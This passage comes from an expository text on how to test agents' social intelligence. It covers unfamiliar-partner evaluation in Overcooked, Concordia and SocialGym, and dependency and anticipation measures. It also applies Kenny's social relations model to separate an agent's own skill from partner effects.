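In 2010 Peter Stone and colleagues described the problem of *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent has to work with team-mates it has not planned or practised with. They proposed comparing two agents by putting each in turn into the same randomly drawn teams. In *zero-shot coordination*, an agent likewise has to cooperate with a partner it has never met. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), there are more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in *Overcooked*.

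Both kinds of test need partners that the evaluated agent hasn't seen. One solution is to train a population of partners and withhold it until the test, so that developers can't tune their agents to it in advance. Such partners can be quite capable, are cheap to run, and play the same way with every agent being evaluated.

Programs trained in the same way may all lack the same behaviour. A common method, fictitious co-play, starts several self-play programs from different random settings and keeps versions from early, middle and late in training, so that the partners vary in skill. In one *Overcooked* kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so partners made this way all learn to make onion soup. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a program that had trained with these partners spoiled a person's attempt to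 make tomato soup. A test that used only onion cooks as partners would have missed this failure.

Testers can deliberately add variety. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh trained partners whose habits worked badly with each other's, then trained a program to cooperate with all of them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people averaged a score of 3.25 when they played with an expert human. This was the only program in the comparison with which they scored higher than that (*p* = 0.045).

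Agents in a large population may still act alike. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of several eight-agent populations would act in the same situations, where 0 means they act identically. In one kitchen, the two most similar members of a population differed by only 0.005, although the training method was meant to encourage variety. A tester who gave all eight equal weight would in effect count one partner twice.

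Melting Pot (Leibo and colleagues, 2021) extended testing with unfamiliar partners to games in which the players' interests partly conflict. Each of its more than 80 test scenarios combines an environment with background agents that the evaluated agents did not meet in training. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia Contest, which applied the same approach to language models. The contest's situations included friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling and workers deciding whether to strike.

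Concordia evaluates agents in two kinds of group. In *visitor* mode, the evaluated agent joins a group of mostly background agents and has to fit in with how they do things. In *resident* mode, copies of the evaluated agent form the majority, and the tester can see whether they keep cooperating when a few outsiders join. This is a sensible use of copies because every evaluated agent faces the same outsiders.

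Twenty-five teams submitted agents that all ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the code they wrote around it. The average score in the final tests was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline. Agents did particularly badly where they needed to persuade others or discourage antisocial behaviour.

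Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development, when the test situations were public. They may have tuned their agents to those situations. The final tests changed the settings as well as the partners, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the new partners. Newer models might also do much better than Gemma 2.

More recent work varies both partners and environments in training. Carroll and colleagues had wondered whether training in many kitchens would force self-play programs to learn more general behavior. Zhang and colleagues found that it does so only partly. In a simple foraging game with unfamiliar partners and layouts, a program trained by self-play in many layouts earned about half as much as one also trained with varied partners.

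Seventy-three people then played *Overcooked* with six programs in two kitchens. The program that had trained with varied partners and kitchens earned the most on average, although four of its five rivals had practised in these two kitchens and it had not. Its training partners were less varied than those of some rivals (0.30 on average, compared with 0.43 for the most varied population). More variety among partners, at least on this measure, evidently doesn't guarantee a better result.

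### People

If an agent will work with people, the most direct test is with people. But people differ, and they learn during the test. Someone who has played five games with five programs may be a better partner in the sixth game.

Testers can deal with practice effects in different ways. Zhang and colleagues had each participant play with all six programs in random order, so practice should have helped all six about equally. Carroll and colleagues gave each participant only one program, so practice could not carry over from one program to another, but some programs might have gotten better players by chance. With either design, nobody can later repeat the test with the same people in the same state.

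The participants also have to resemble the people the agent will meet. Those in Carroll and colleagues' experiment were aged 20 to 59 and came from an online marketplace for small tasks. They would be poor test participants for a kitchen robot intended for care homes.

Human models like the one in the *Overcooked* experiments are much cheaper to use than people, and a tester can run them as often as necessary, but they are cruder. Carroll and colleagues' models sometimes kept repeating a useless action, so the researchers added a rule that made them move at random when they got stuck. A sensible compromise is to use such models for most of the testing and check the main results with people. When the evaluated agents are people, a tester may prefer artificial partners that treat everyone alike.

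### A fixed language model

A language model is the easiest partner to obtain for tests that involve conversation. It can play a landlord or a jealous friend without new training, and a tester can use the same version with every evaluated agent. However, the results might differ with another model as the partner.

In September 2026, Gong, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* with four versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. The first was the original model, and the second was the original with an instruction to be concise. The third was trained with a larger model's feedback on its remarks. The fourth, called TACT, was also trained with suggested improvements to those remarks, chosen partly by how a partner replied to them.

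Each version had 450 SOTOPIA conversations with each of three partners: the original Qwen model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a copy of itself. The table shows the average goal scores, which another model assigned on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Evaluated agent | With the original Qwen | With Llama | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.33 | 4.99 | 4.58 |
| Concise instruction | 4.69 | 4.68 | 4.77 |
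| Feedback training | 4.96 | 5.55 | 5.25 |
| TACT | 5.61 | 5.81 | 6.03 |

TACT ranked first and feedback training second with every partner. The order of the other two depended on the partner, because the concise instruction helped with Qwen but hurt with Llama. In a population of these two partners, the original model would rank above the concise one if Llama had more than about 54% of the weight. TACT's lead over feedback training also varied, from 0.26 with Llama to 0.78 with copies.

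The order changed more on the 70 hardest conversations, which are part of the 450.

| Evaluated agent | With the original Qwen | With Llama | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.46 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| Concise instruction | 3.86 | 3.59 | 3.84 |
| Feedback training | 3.69 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| TACT | 4.37 | 3.90 | 4.21 |

TACT was still first, and the concise model was now always second. The feedback-trained model beat the original by 0.23 with Qwen as the partner, roughly tied with it with Llama, and lost to it by 0.74 with copies.

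Some of these differences may be due to chance. The original model should have the same partner whether it talks to "the original Qwen" or to "a copy of itself", yet its scores in the two conditions differ by 0.25 over all conversations and by 0.27 over the hardest ones. Either chance or some difference in procedure must explain this, and other gaps of that size may have the same explanation. The feedback-trained model's large drop with copies is harder to explain this way.

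The partner also affected how much text the models produced. TACT's developers wanted it to reach its goals in fewer words. Across all conversations, it produced about 9% less text than the feedback-trained model when its partner was Llama, but 24% more when its partner was a copy of itself.

We can therefore be fairly confident that TACT ranks first with the partners in this experiment, but they were all small language models, and two of the three conditions used versions of the same one. The results don't show how TACT would do with people or with a much stronger model. A tester who can run the full test with only one language model as a partner should at least repeat part of it with a model from another family.

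### Matching the population to a purpose

The best population of other agents depends on how the score will be used. Suppose an online marketplace needs an agent to sell furniture, and 80% of its buyers are people while 20% are automated buying programs. The population should have the same proportions, with people who resemble the site's customers and several of the programs used there. If a warehouse runs 50 identical robots, a robot should be tested with copies of itself, and it doesn't matter if outsiders would find its behavior confusing.

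When test partners match the everyday mixture, the average score can hide failures against rare but important partners. If 1% of a marketplace's buyers are fraudsters, an agent that falls for every trick will lose little of its average score, because fraudsters have only 1% of the weight. The marketplace could increase their weight, but the overall score would then no longer describe ordinary business. Reporting the score against fraudsters separately is clearer.

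A researcher who wants to compare training methods has no customers to model the other agents on. Agents that other laboratories can obtain are useful because they let anyone repeat the test. The population should include different kinds of program, some with unusual aims, and the researcher should check that they behave differently. Keeping some of the programs secret makes it harder for developers to tune their own agents to the test.

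Claiming that an agent is socially intelligent in general requires a much wider population of partners, and no finite population will include every kind. The claim is safer if the agent scores higher than its competitors with every partner, as TACT did, than if it does so only on average.

### When the population changes

A test's population of other agents goes out of date as companies withdraw language models, people get used to talking to machines, and developers learn how to beat the test's partners. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) argues that an agent's performance generally changes with its context, which can include other agents, so intelligence belongs to the agent and its context together. On this view, an old score is still correct for the old population but may not hold for the new one.

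If only the weights change, a tester who has kept the result for each partner can simply recalculate the average. If a new partner joins a two-player test with weight *w*, and the old partners keep their relative weights, the new score is

(1 − *w*) × old score + *w* × result with the new partner.

The last term is unknown until somebody runs the new games. But when rewards lie between −1 and 1, the new score is within *w* of (1 − *w*) times the old one.

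In the original prisoner's dilemma population, the defector scored 0.47 and the reciprocator 0.20. If a new partner gets 10% of the weight, the defector's score must lie between 0.32 and 0.52, and the reciprocator's between 0.08 and 0.28, so the defector stays ahead whatever the new partner does. In general, a lead of *g* is safe if the new partner's weight is below *g*/(*g* + 2), which is about 12% here.

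Larger games are more sensitive to changes in the population of other agents. In five-a-side football, the evaluated agent plays with or against nine others. If the tester draws each one separately from a population in which 10% of the players are new, about 61% of line-ups will contain at least one new player. Most of the old results will then be for line-ups that make up only about 39% of the new test.

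When a new partner completely replaces an old one, a correction may fail to convert old scores into new ones. In Gong and colleagues' results, replacing Qwen with Llama raised the original model's score by 0.66 and TACT's by 0.20, but left the concise model's almost unchanged. Adding the same number to every old score would have put some agents in the wrong order. Even the score for playing at random can change. In the nine-cell experiments, the random mover averaged 0 on its own but slightly less than 0 alongside other programs, because they had taken most of the positive rewards.

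The reliable solution is to test the old agents again, so testers should keep working copies of the agents and their partners. If that is too expensive, they can test a few old agents with both the old and new partners and see whether the agents' ranking changes. They can also replace only some of the partners at a time and publish the results with the remaining partners separately. In two-player games, those results are still comparable with earlier years. None of this is possible with a language model that only its owner could run and has since switched off.

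## Choosing environments and roles, and checking that the test is social

Even with well-chosen partners and opponents, a test may not measure anything social. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo show this with two identical mazes. One agent in each maze has to find its way out, and neither can see or obstruct the other. Suppose an agent's result is 1 if it gets out and −1 if it doesn't. If the tester gives both agents the average of their results, a good maze-solver gets 1 with a good partner and 0 with a hopeless one. If the tester instead gives each agent half the difference between its own result and the other's, the good maze-solver gets 0 against another good one and 1 against a hopeless one.

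Putting two agents in a test and linking their rewards is not enough to make the test social. The first version looks like a team game and the second like a contest, and in both, an agent's reward depends on who the other agent is. But both agents are still just solving mazes, and neither can affect the other's route. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo propose several checks that a tester can run on an environment and a population together.

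### Whether the other agents matter

*Action dependency* measures how much an evaluated agent's behaviour changes when the other agents change. The tester compares what the evaluated agent does in every pair of different line-ups. The tester then averages the differences, weighting each pair by the product of the two line-ups' weights. In the simplest version, the difference is 1 if the two action sequences differ at all and 0 if they are the same. *Reward dependency* is calculated the same way from the agent's average rewards.

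In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where 60% of partners are cooperators, 20% are reciprocators and 20% are defectors, the pair of cooperator and reciprocator has a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Cooperator and defector also have a weight of 0.12, and reciprocator and defector have 0.04, for a total of 0.28. An evaluated reciprocator always cooperates with cooperators and other reciprocators, but defects against a defector from the second round on. Its actions differ only in the two pairs that include the defector, so its action dependency is (0.12 + 0.04)/0.28 = 0.57.

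| Evaluated agent | Action dependency | Reward dependency | Correlation with the partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0 | 0.57 | −1 |
| Reciprocator | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Defector | 0 | 0.86 | −1 |

The defector has the highest reward dependency but no action dependency, because it does the same thing whoever it meets. These values reflect the defector's behaviour rather than the game, so a tester should average over several evaluated agents. With equal weights, the averages for these three agents are 0.19 for action dependency and 0.67 for reward dependency.

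In the mazes, an agent that just looks for the exit has an action dependency of 0, which shows that the test isn't social. But this check can fail. Suppose the agents solve many mazes in a row, and one of them changes its method whenever its reward is low. If the tester averages the agents' rewards, the partner's failures will also make that agent change its method, so its actions will depend on a partner it doesn't know exists. The tester could prevent this by withholding the rewards until all the mazes are done.

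The yes-or-no comparison is also crude, because it gives the same result whether two agents interact throughout a game or only in its first few moves. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest counting how many changes would turn one sequence of actions into the other, or comparing how often the agent takes each action. When comparing average rewards, a tester needs to allow for chance, since two averages from real games will nearly always differ slightly.

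### Whether interests are shared or opposed

*Slot reward dependency* is the correlation between the rewards in two slots as the line-up changes. It is 1 for team-mates and −1 for opponents in a two-team game where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma it depends on the players (see the last column of the table). A reciprocator does well exactly when its partner does, but a defector gains at its partner's expense. A correlation of 0 doesn't prove that the slots are independent, so the tester should check reward dependency first.

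The tester describes a whole environment by averaging the correlations over all pairs of slots. In five-a-side football, each player has four team-mates and five opponents, so the average is (4 − 5)/9 = −1/9. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo estimate the average at 0 for robot football, which is close to −1/9 but doesn't follow from their formula.

The choice of roles also affects the result. In a game where three predators chase one prey, half the pairs of slots are team-mates and half are opponents, so the average is 0. If the tester evaluates agents only as predators, the prey's slot gets no weight and the same formula gives 1. The game then appears purely cooperative, although the predators still have an opponent.

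### Whether anticipation pays

A socially intelligent agent should benefit from anticipating what others will do. To measure this in competition, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define *competitive anticipation* as the agent's average reward against a particular opponent minus its average reward against an opponent that moves at random, divided by 2. In matching pennies, a copier in slot 1 averages 1 against an opponent that always shows tails and 0 against a random one, so its competitive anticipation is (1 − 0)/2 = 1/2.

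*Cooperative anticipation* applies to team-mates. The tester adds up the rewards two agents get when they play together, subtracts the reward each gets with a random team-mate, and divides by 4. Suppose two walkers on a narrow path both get 1 if they keep to the same side and −1 if they don't. Two agents that always keep left get 1 each, but each would average 0 with a random team-mate, so the result is (2 − 0)/4 = 1/2.

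However, the two walkers just happen to have the same habit and don't anticipate anything. The competitive measure has the same weakness. A defector in the prisoner's dilemma averages 1 against a cooperator and 1/3 against a random player, for an anticipation score of 1/3, without looking at what its opponent does. The formula measures whether a particular opponent or partner is easier to do well with than a random one. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe it as an approximation and call the underlying idea "very elusive".

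A random partner can also be a misleading baseline in larger teams. If a plan needs all five members, one random member may ruin it, and the result won't show how well any two of the others work together.

### Whether the test tells agents apart

A test can be highly social and still give every agent the same score. *Fine discrimination* compares two evaluated agents' results in each line-up and averages the differences, while *coarse discrimination* compares only their overall scores. In a population of 40% cooperators, 40% reciprocators and 20% defectors, an evaluated defector and an evaluated reciprocator both score 0.20, so their coarse discrimination is 0. But they get different rewards with cooperators and with reciprocators, so their fine discrimination is 0.8 if each comparison records only whether the rewards differ. Publishing only the overall scores would hide this large difference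 in how the two agents get their results.

### Five games

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo applied the checks to matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma, a predator-prey game, Pac-Man and RoboCup Soccer. Their predator-prey game takes place on a 4 × 4 grid with some blocked cells. Three predators start in three corners and have six moves to catch a prey that starts in the fourth. In Pac-Man, four ghosts chase a player collecting pills in a maze.

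For the dependency and discrimination measures, they looked for the worst and the best population a tester could choose. With the worst population, action and reward dependency are 0 in all five games, whichever agents the tester evaluates. They proved this for the first three games and estimated it for Pac-Man and RoboCup. To get these zeros, the tester only has to fill the population with agents that behave identically.

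The results with the best population differ between games. The table gives the lowest value any evaluated agents could have with that population, followed by the full ranges of the other measures.

| Measure | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed action dependency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guaranteed reward dependency | 0 | 1 | about 13/28 |
| Guaranteed fine discrimination | 0 | 0 | 0 |
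| Slot reward dependency | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Competitive anticipation | −1/2 to 1/2 | −2/3 to 2/3 | −1 to 1/2 |
| Cooperative anticipation | not defined | not defined | −1 to 1 |

All of these values have proofs except 13/28, which is an approximation. Two other results are conjectures. One is that a bad population can remove all discrimination from the prisoner's dilemma, and the other is that reward dependency can reach 1 in predator-prey.

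The prisoner's dilemma guarantees a reward dependency of 1 if the population consists of one cooperator and one defector, since every agent does better with the cooperator. Matching pennies can't guarantee this because a random player breaks even against everyone. But the guarantee in the prisoner's dilemma comes entirely from the payoffs, so it also holds for an agent that ignores its partner.

No population can guarantee action dependency in these three games, since an agent can always ignore the others. RoboCup is a slight exception, because a robot can knock another over, forcing it to get up.

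Cooperative anticipation isn't defined for the two smallest games because their teams have only one member. This is odd for the prisoner's dilemma, where one move is called cooperating. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that a tester could measure it by treating both players as one team and giving each the average of their rewards.

For Pac-Man and RoboCup, the values are all informal estimates. The researchers judged that cooperative anticipation covers almost the full range in both, and that Pac-Man leans slightly towards cooperation because the four ghosts are on the same side. Both games, like nearly every environment a tester would want to use, are too complicated for the kind of proof that works on a 4 × 4 grid.

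The best population for one check may be a poor one for another, so a single test might not achieve all the best values. A real test uses one particular population, and its builder should calculate the measures for that population.

### Why none of the five is valid

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that a test of social intelligence can be invalid because it leaves out some social abilities or because it also measures other abilities. They conclude that none of the five games is a valid test by itself.

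Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma are too narrow as tests of social intelligence. Matching pennies involves only competition, and a program written just for that game may beat people at it. Some researchers have still proposed it as an intelligence test, because a player has to find patterns in an opponent's moves to do better than chance. The prisoner's dilemma lets players help or exploit each other, but it has no teams. An opponent who always defects can also limit even the most intelligent player to a poor result.

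Predator-prey and Pac-Man stop being informative once the agents are fairly capable. Three predators that coordinate properly will always catch the prey, so a better team can't get a higher score and even a brilliant prey will lose. Pac-Man has the same problem when all four ghosts cooperate.

RoboCup stays difficult as the players improve, because better opponents defend better. But it fails as a test of social intelligence because it also requires skills that aren't social, such as predicting where a kicked ball will go. A robot with poor ball control will lose however well it understands its team-mates.

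The researchers suggest that a better environment should have at least two teams of two or more agents, so that it tests both cooperation and competition. Its spaces should vary, so that no agent can specialise in one layout. It should have no easy equilibrium, meaning a set of moves that every capable agent soon settles on, because those agents would then all score alike. Agents should also be able to affect which actions are open to the others, which was almost impossible in the five games.

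These requirements are sensible, but a single game is unlikely to meet them all. A tester can combine many games, so that one covers what another leaves out.

### SocialGym: 22 games from every side

He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, took this approach with language models. Their benchmark has 22 games in five families:

- six simple games of repeated choices, including the prisoner's dilemma
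- four economic games about sharing, trading and bargaining
- four bluffing games
- six hidden-role games, in which some players secretly belong to an opposing side
- two games of alliances and voting

The rules of each game determine the result, so the scores don't depend on a judge's opinion. Ten models, from GPT-5-mini down to one with 1.7 billion parameters, played every game in every role against the other nine, in a total of 4,588 matches. In the hidden-role games, one model controlled all the players on a side. For 18 of the games, the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, on which a player rated 200 points higher should win about three times in four.

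GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o came first and second overall, but no model was best at everything. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, came last overall but first in three games. None of the ten was a leading model by late 2026, so the particular ratings matter less than how much they varied.

Model rankings differed between game families. The overall ranking correlated at 0.96 with the ranking in hidden-role games, 0.55 with that in simple repeated games, 0.47 with that in bluffing games and 0.04 with that in economic games. In bluffing games, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model came third and the 27-billion-parameter one came last. The economic result is the least certain because only two of those games had ratings.

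Ratings also depended on role. In Resistance, players choose teams for missions that hidden spies try to sabotage. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating on the Resistance side (1296) and Qwen2.5-3B the lowest (603), but both were middling as spies (1076 and 1050). The game favours neither side when everyone moves at random, so these differences between roles come from the models. In Chameleon, however, random play already gives one side a lead of 200 points. A tester should find out how much advantage each role gives before concluding that an agent is better at it.

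A high rating can also have little to do with social skill. Insider is one of the games in which the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, got the highest rating. Players ask questions to find a secret word, and one of them, the Insider, already knows the word and has to help without being noticed. Qwen3-1.7B asked such poor questions that the Insider usually had to say the word, and was then easy to identify. Its players caught the Insider in 76% of the games where someone found the word, compared with 26% for GPT-5-mini, whose better questions made it easier for the Insider to go unnoticed.

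The scoring introduces another problem, which can be seen in the slot reward dependency. In two-player games, He and colleagues give the win to whoever has more points, so the players' interests are completely opposed, with a correlation of −1, even in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that always defects can then never lose, because no partner can finish with more points. Two agents that cooperate throughout only draw. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo found the prisoner's dilemma most useful for its range of slot reward dependency, from −1 to 1, which counting wins removes.

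Bargaining shows how this affects the results. Two players take turns proposing how to split ten tokens, and neither gets any if the other refuses. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half, and won 56% of its games. GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76% of its games. Refusing these offers is better for a player who only wants to finish ahead, but worse for one who wants tokens. He et al. partly address this by excluding four cooperation and coordination games from the overall rating, but the rating still includes bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma.

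### Applying the checks to Werewolves

Werewolves is a hidden-role game with two teams of several members each, as Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo recommend. Two of the six players are werewolves and four are villagers. The werewolves kill a player each night, and by day everyone discusses who the werewolves are and votes to remove a player. One villager, the Seer, can inspect another player each night. The villagers win if they remove both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are at least as many of them as villagers.

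Rewards depend on the other agents. GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves when other models played the villagers, but only 37% when it played the villagers too. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, its average reward as the werewolves falls from 0.78 to −0.26, which is much too large a drop to be due to chance.

The players' interests are mixed. A werewolf has one team-mate and four opponents, so its average correlation with the other slots is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. For a villager, who has three team-mates and two opponents, it is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. The average over all six slots is about −0.07, close to the value for football. A tester mainly interested in cooperation should therefore give more weight to the villagers' slots.

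Votes provide evidence about action dependency. A villager without private information who ignored everyone else would vote for a werewolf no more often than chance. GPT-5-mini's villagers voted for a werewolf 77% of the time, compared with 39% for random voting. Some of this difference comes from the Seer, who learns a player's identity through the game's rules rather than from anyone's behaviour.

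He and colleagues separated the two by rerunning the same 270 games without discussion. The Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy dropped from 53% to 40%, about the same as random voting. What other players said had therefore been changing their votes.

| Condition | Games won by the werewolves | Games won by GPT-5-mini's villagers |
|---|---|---|
| With discussion | 56% | 96% |
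| Private reasoning in place of discussion | 69% | 22% |
| No discussion | 73% | 30% |

The middle condition matters because writing a message also gives a model a chance to think. When the models could write out their reasoning but nobody else saw it, the villagers did little better than with no discussion, and those played by GPT-5-mini did no better at all, so the benefit came from hearing the others. This comparison is stronger evidence that a test is social than any of the 2014 measures, because it removes the social part of the game and leaves nearly everything else unchanged.

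Discussion also accounts for most of the spread in the models' ratings. Without discussion, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings in Werewolves shrank from 725 points to 232, although the models stayed in nearly the same order.

Competitive anticipation is misleading here. He and colleagues also had the models play against opponents that moved at random. Across the hidden-role games, the typical model rated 205 points above the random player, so it should win about 76% of its games against that player and half against an equally rated model. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average reward is 0.53 against the random player and 0 against the equally rated model, so competitive anticipation is (0 − 0.53)/2 = −0.26.

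The result would be negative with any of the ten models as the opponent, because all of them rated above the random player in these games. Capable opponents are harder to beat than random ones, and the formula can't separate this difficulty from the value of anticipating them, so a negative result doesn't show that understanding one's opponents is a disadvantage in Werewolves. The formula works best for opponents that are predictable but not very good, such as the one that always shows tails.

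### Communication and deception

The 2014 checks include nothing specific to communication or deception, as Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge. A lie counts only as an action that may change what others do. A tester who wants to know whether agents can keep a secret or detect a lie has to look at what the agents did in particular games.

In Chameleon, for example, every player except one, the Chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a clue, and then they discuss who the Chameleon is. The players who know the word have to show this to each other without revealing it, because a Chameleon who gets caught can still guess it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word as their clue, but they named it in the discussion while explaining how the clues fitted together. GPT-5-mini did this in 70% of its games and GPT-4o in 96%. A caught Chameleon then guessed correctly 63% of the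 time, compared with 15% when nobody had named the word.

The game would score well on action and reward dependency, but neither check would reveal this mistake. The instructions may have contributed to it, because they listed the Chameleon among the players in the discussion but didn't warn the others that it could read what they wrote.

### Separating social from general intelligence

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo would like to subtract from the score any problems that an agent can solve with general intelligence alone, and any where no kind of intelligence helps, but they don't have a method for this. For example, any test that takes place in a space also measures spatial ability, and it is hard to tell how much of the score is due to that ability. The 2012 experiments, which took place in a space of nine cells, had the same difficulty.

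In written games, a model can lose because it formats its moves badly, just as a robot can lose because it has poor ball control. SocialGym requires each move in a fixed format, and the game engine couldn't use 11.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's replies as written, compared with 0.6% of GPT-5-mini's. Most of the failures were in one complicated trading game.

Across the ten models, ratings in hidden-role games correlated at 0.81 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.90 and 0.87 with two tests of theory of mind. The hidden-role games may therefore largely measure general ability. The difference between 0.81 and 0.90 means very little, because with only ten models a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95.

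Keeping secrets seems more distinct from general ability. Models that avoided revealing the word in Chameleon, or the location in the similar game Spyfall, also tended to do well on one of the theory-of-mind tests, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.91. Secret-keeping correlated less with general tests, at between 0.34 and 0.51. The sample is still tiny, but the gap is larger and appears in both games.

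A test's correlation with general ability doesn't show on its own whether the test is social. Ratings in the economic games correlated at about −0.05 with MMLU-Pro, but a test that measured nothing would also have a correlation near zero. A social test could correlate highly with general ability, because general reasoning helps people work out what others want, and an agent that reasons better may be better at dealing with others. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo leave open whether social and general intelligence can be fully separated. They consider that general intelligence might be a special case of social intelligence, in which the other agents hardly matter.

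For most purposes, a tester doesn't need a complete separation and can often just make the agents equal in the other abilities the test requires. If every football robot has the same body and the same ball-control software, their results will differ mostly because of how they play with and against others. The Concordia Contest did something similar by requiring every team to use the same language model. When the agents can't be made equal, as with people or with models from different companies, the tester can run each game with and without its social part, as He and colleagues did with discussion, and report both results.

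## Separating an individual's skill from the effect of its partners

When an agent's results depend heavily on its partners, it may be unclear whether the agent has any social skill of its own. Suppose a saleswoman does very well with one customer. She may be good with customers in general, this customer may buy from anybody, or the two of them may get on well. Even a hundred sales to the same customer wouldn't show which explanation is right. To isolate an agent's own skill, the tester has to vary its partners and see what stays the same in its results.

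### Kenny's social relations model

Psychologists who study how people see each other have the same problem. The encyclopedia entry *Social Relations Model* gives the example of a four-person team in which A trusts B a great deal. Perhaps everyone in this team trusts everyone, or A trusts people easily, or B is unusually trustworthy, or A trusts B in particular. The psychologist David Kenny developed the social relations model to separate these possibilities. It divides the result that agent *i* gets with partner *j* into four parts:

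*X*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ + *r*ᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean. The individual effect *a*ᵢ is how far *i*'s average over all partners lies above that mean, and the partner effect *p*ⱼ is how far everyone's average with *j* lies above it. The pair effect *r*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* calls these three the actor, partner and relationship effects.

The model works on any table of agents and partners, including the table of long-run rewards in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that table, all three kinds of partner count equally.

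| Evaluated agent | With a cooperator | With a reciprocator | With a defector | Average | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1.00 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Reciprocator | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Defector | 1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.11 | −0.56 | 0.04 | |
| Partner effect | 0.52 | 0.07 | −0.59 | | |

A defector gets 1 with a cooperator. The overall mean (0.04), the defector's individual effect (0.07) and the cooperator's partner effect (0.52) add up to 0.63, which leaves a pair effect of 0.37. The same subtraction gives the other eight pair effects.

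| Evaluated agent | With a cooperator | With a reciprocator | With a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | −0.07 | 0.37 | −0.30 |
| Reciprocator | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Defector | 0.37 | −0.52 | 0.15 |

Squaring each effect and adding up the squares over the nine cells shows how much each of the three kinds of effect contributes to the variation. Of the total of 2.77, individual effects contribute 0.10 (about 4%), partner effects 1.88 (about 68%) and pair effects 0.79 (about 29%).

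The partner effects (the 68%) don't change the ranking of agents that meet the same partners, because an easy partner raises every agent's reward by the same amount. This holds even though the 68% looks like the strongest evidence that scores are relative. The pair effects (the 29%) can change the ranking. The reciprocator and the defector have the same individual effect, but the defector earns more with cooperators and less with reciprocators than the individual and partner effects predict, while the reciprocator shows the opposite pattern.

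Their tie therefore depends on counting the three kinds of partner equally. If 60% of partners are cooperators and the other two kinds make up 20% each, the defector's individual effect rises to 0.22 and the reciprocator's falls to −0.04. The individual's share of the variation also rises, to about 10%. In a symmetric two-player game like this one, an agent's score under Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's formula is the overall mean plus its individual effect, so the defector scores 0.47 in this population.

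The formula leaves out the agent's partner effect, which is what others get from meeting it. Kenny explains that in studies of liking, the individual effect is how much a person likes others, and the partner effect is that person's popularity. The two effects are negatively correlated (−0.80) in the prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperator does worst itself but is the best partner.

### Allowing for the partners nobody sampled

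Kenny's model treats the people in a study as a random sample from a larger population. This matters because pair effects don't average out completely when each person has only a few partners, so someone who happens to suit three of their four partners will look generally skilled.

Kenny demonstrates this with six people who all rate each other. The variance of their estimated individual effects is 1.77, but it rises to 1.89 when he analyses the same ratings as if they came from groups of five, and to 2.11 for groups of four. He corrects for this by subtracting a fraction of the pair variance, with the fraction set by group size, and gets 1.31 for all three sizes. That is an estimate of what the variance would be if each person had infinitely many partners.

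The correction can be large. Suppose the cooperator, reciprocator and defector were a random sample from a much larger set of strategies. The variance of their three averages is 0.016, and the correction for three partners subtracts a third of the pair variance, or 0.066, which leaves −0.049. A true variance can't be negative, so a negative estimate is usually treated as zero. On this evidence, a tester would have no reason to expect the small differences between the three agents' averages to persist with new partners from the larger set. If the three strategies are the whole population, however, no correction is needed and the 4% is exact.

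When the partners are people, chance also affects the result. Two colleagues may do badly together because they don't suit each other or because one of them slept badly. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to measure the same pair at least twice.

### Moving people between teams

In a team, everybody gets the same reward, so one team's result doesn't show who was responsible for it. Kenny (2023) extends the model to this case by placing each person in several groups, which can show whether groups do better when a particular person is in them.

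Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, ran an experiment with 255 people, mostly students. Each person first did three tasks alone: memorising words, pictures and stories, finding the highest value of an unknown function by guessing, and completing patterns of shapes. Then, over two laboratory visits, the researchers randomly assigned each person to about four different groups of three (343 groups in all), which did group versions of the same tasks. They used the members' individual scores to predict how well each group should do. They called a person a "team player" if that person's groups consistently did better than predicted.

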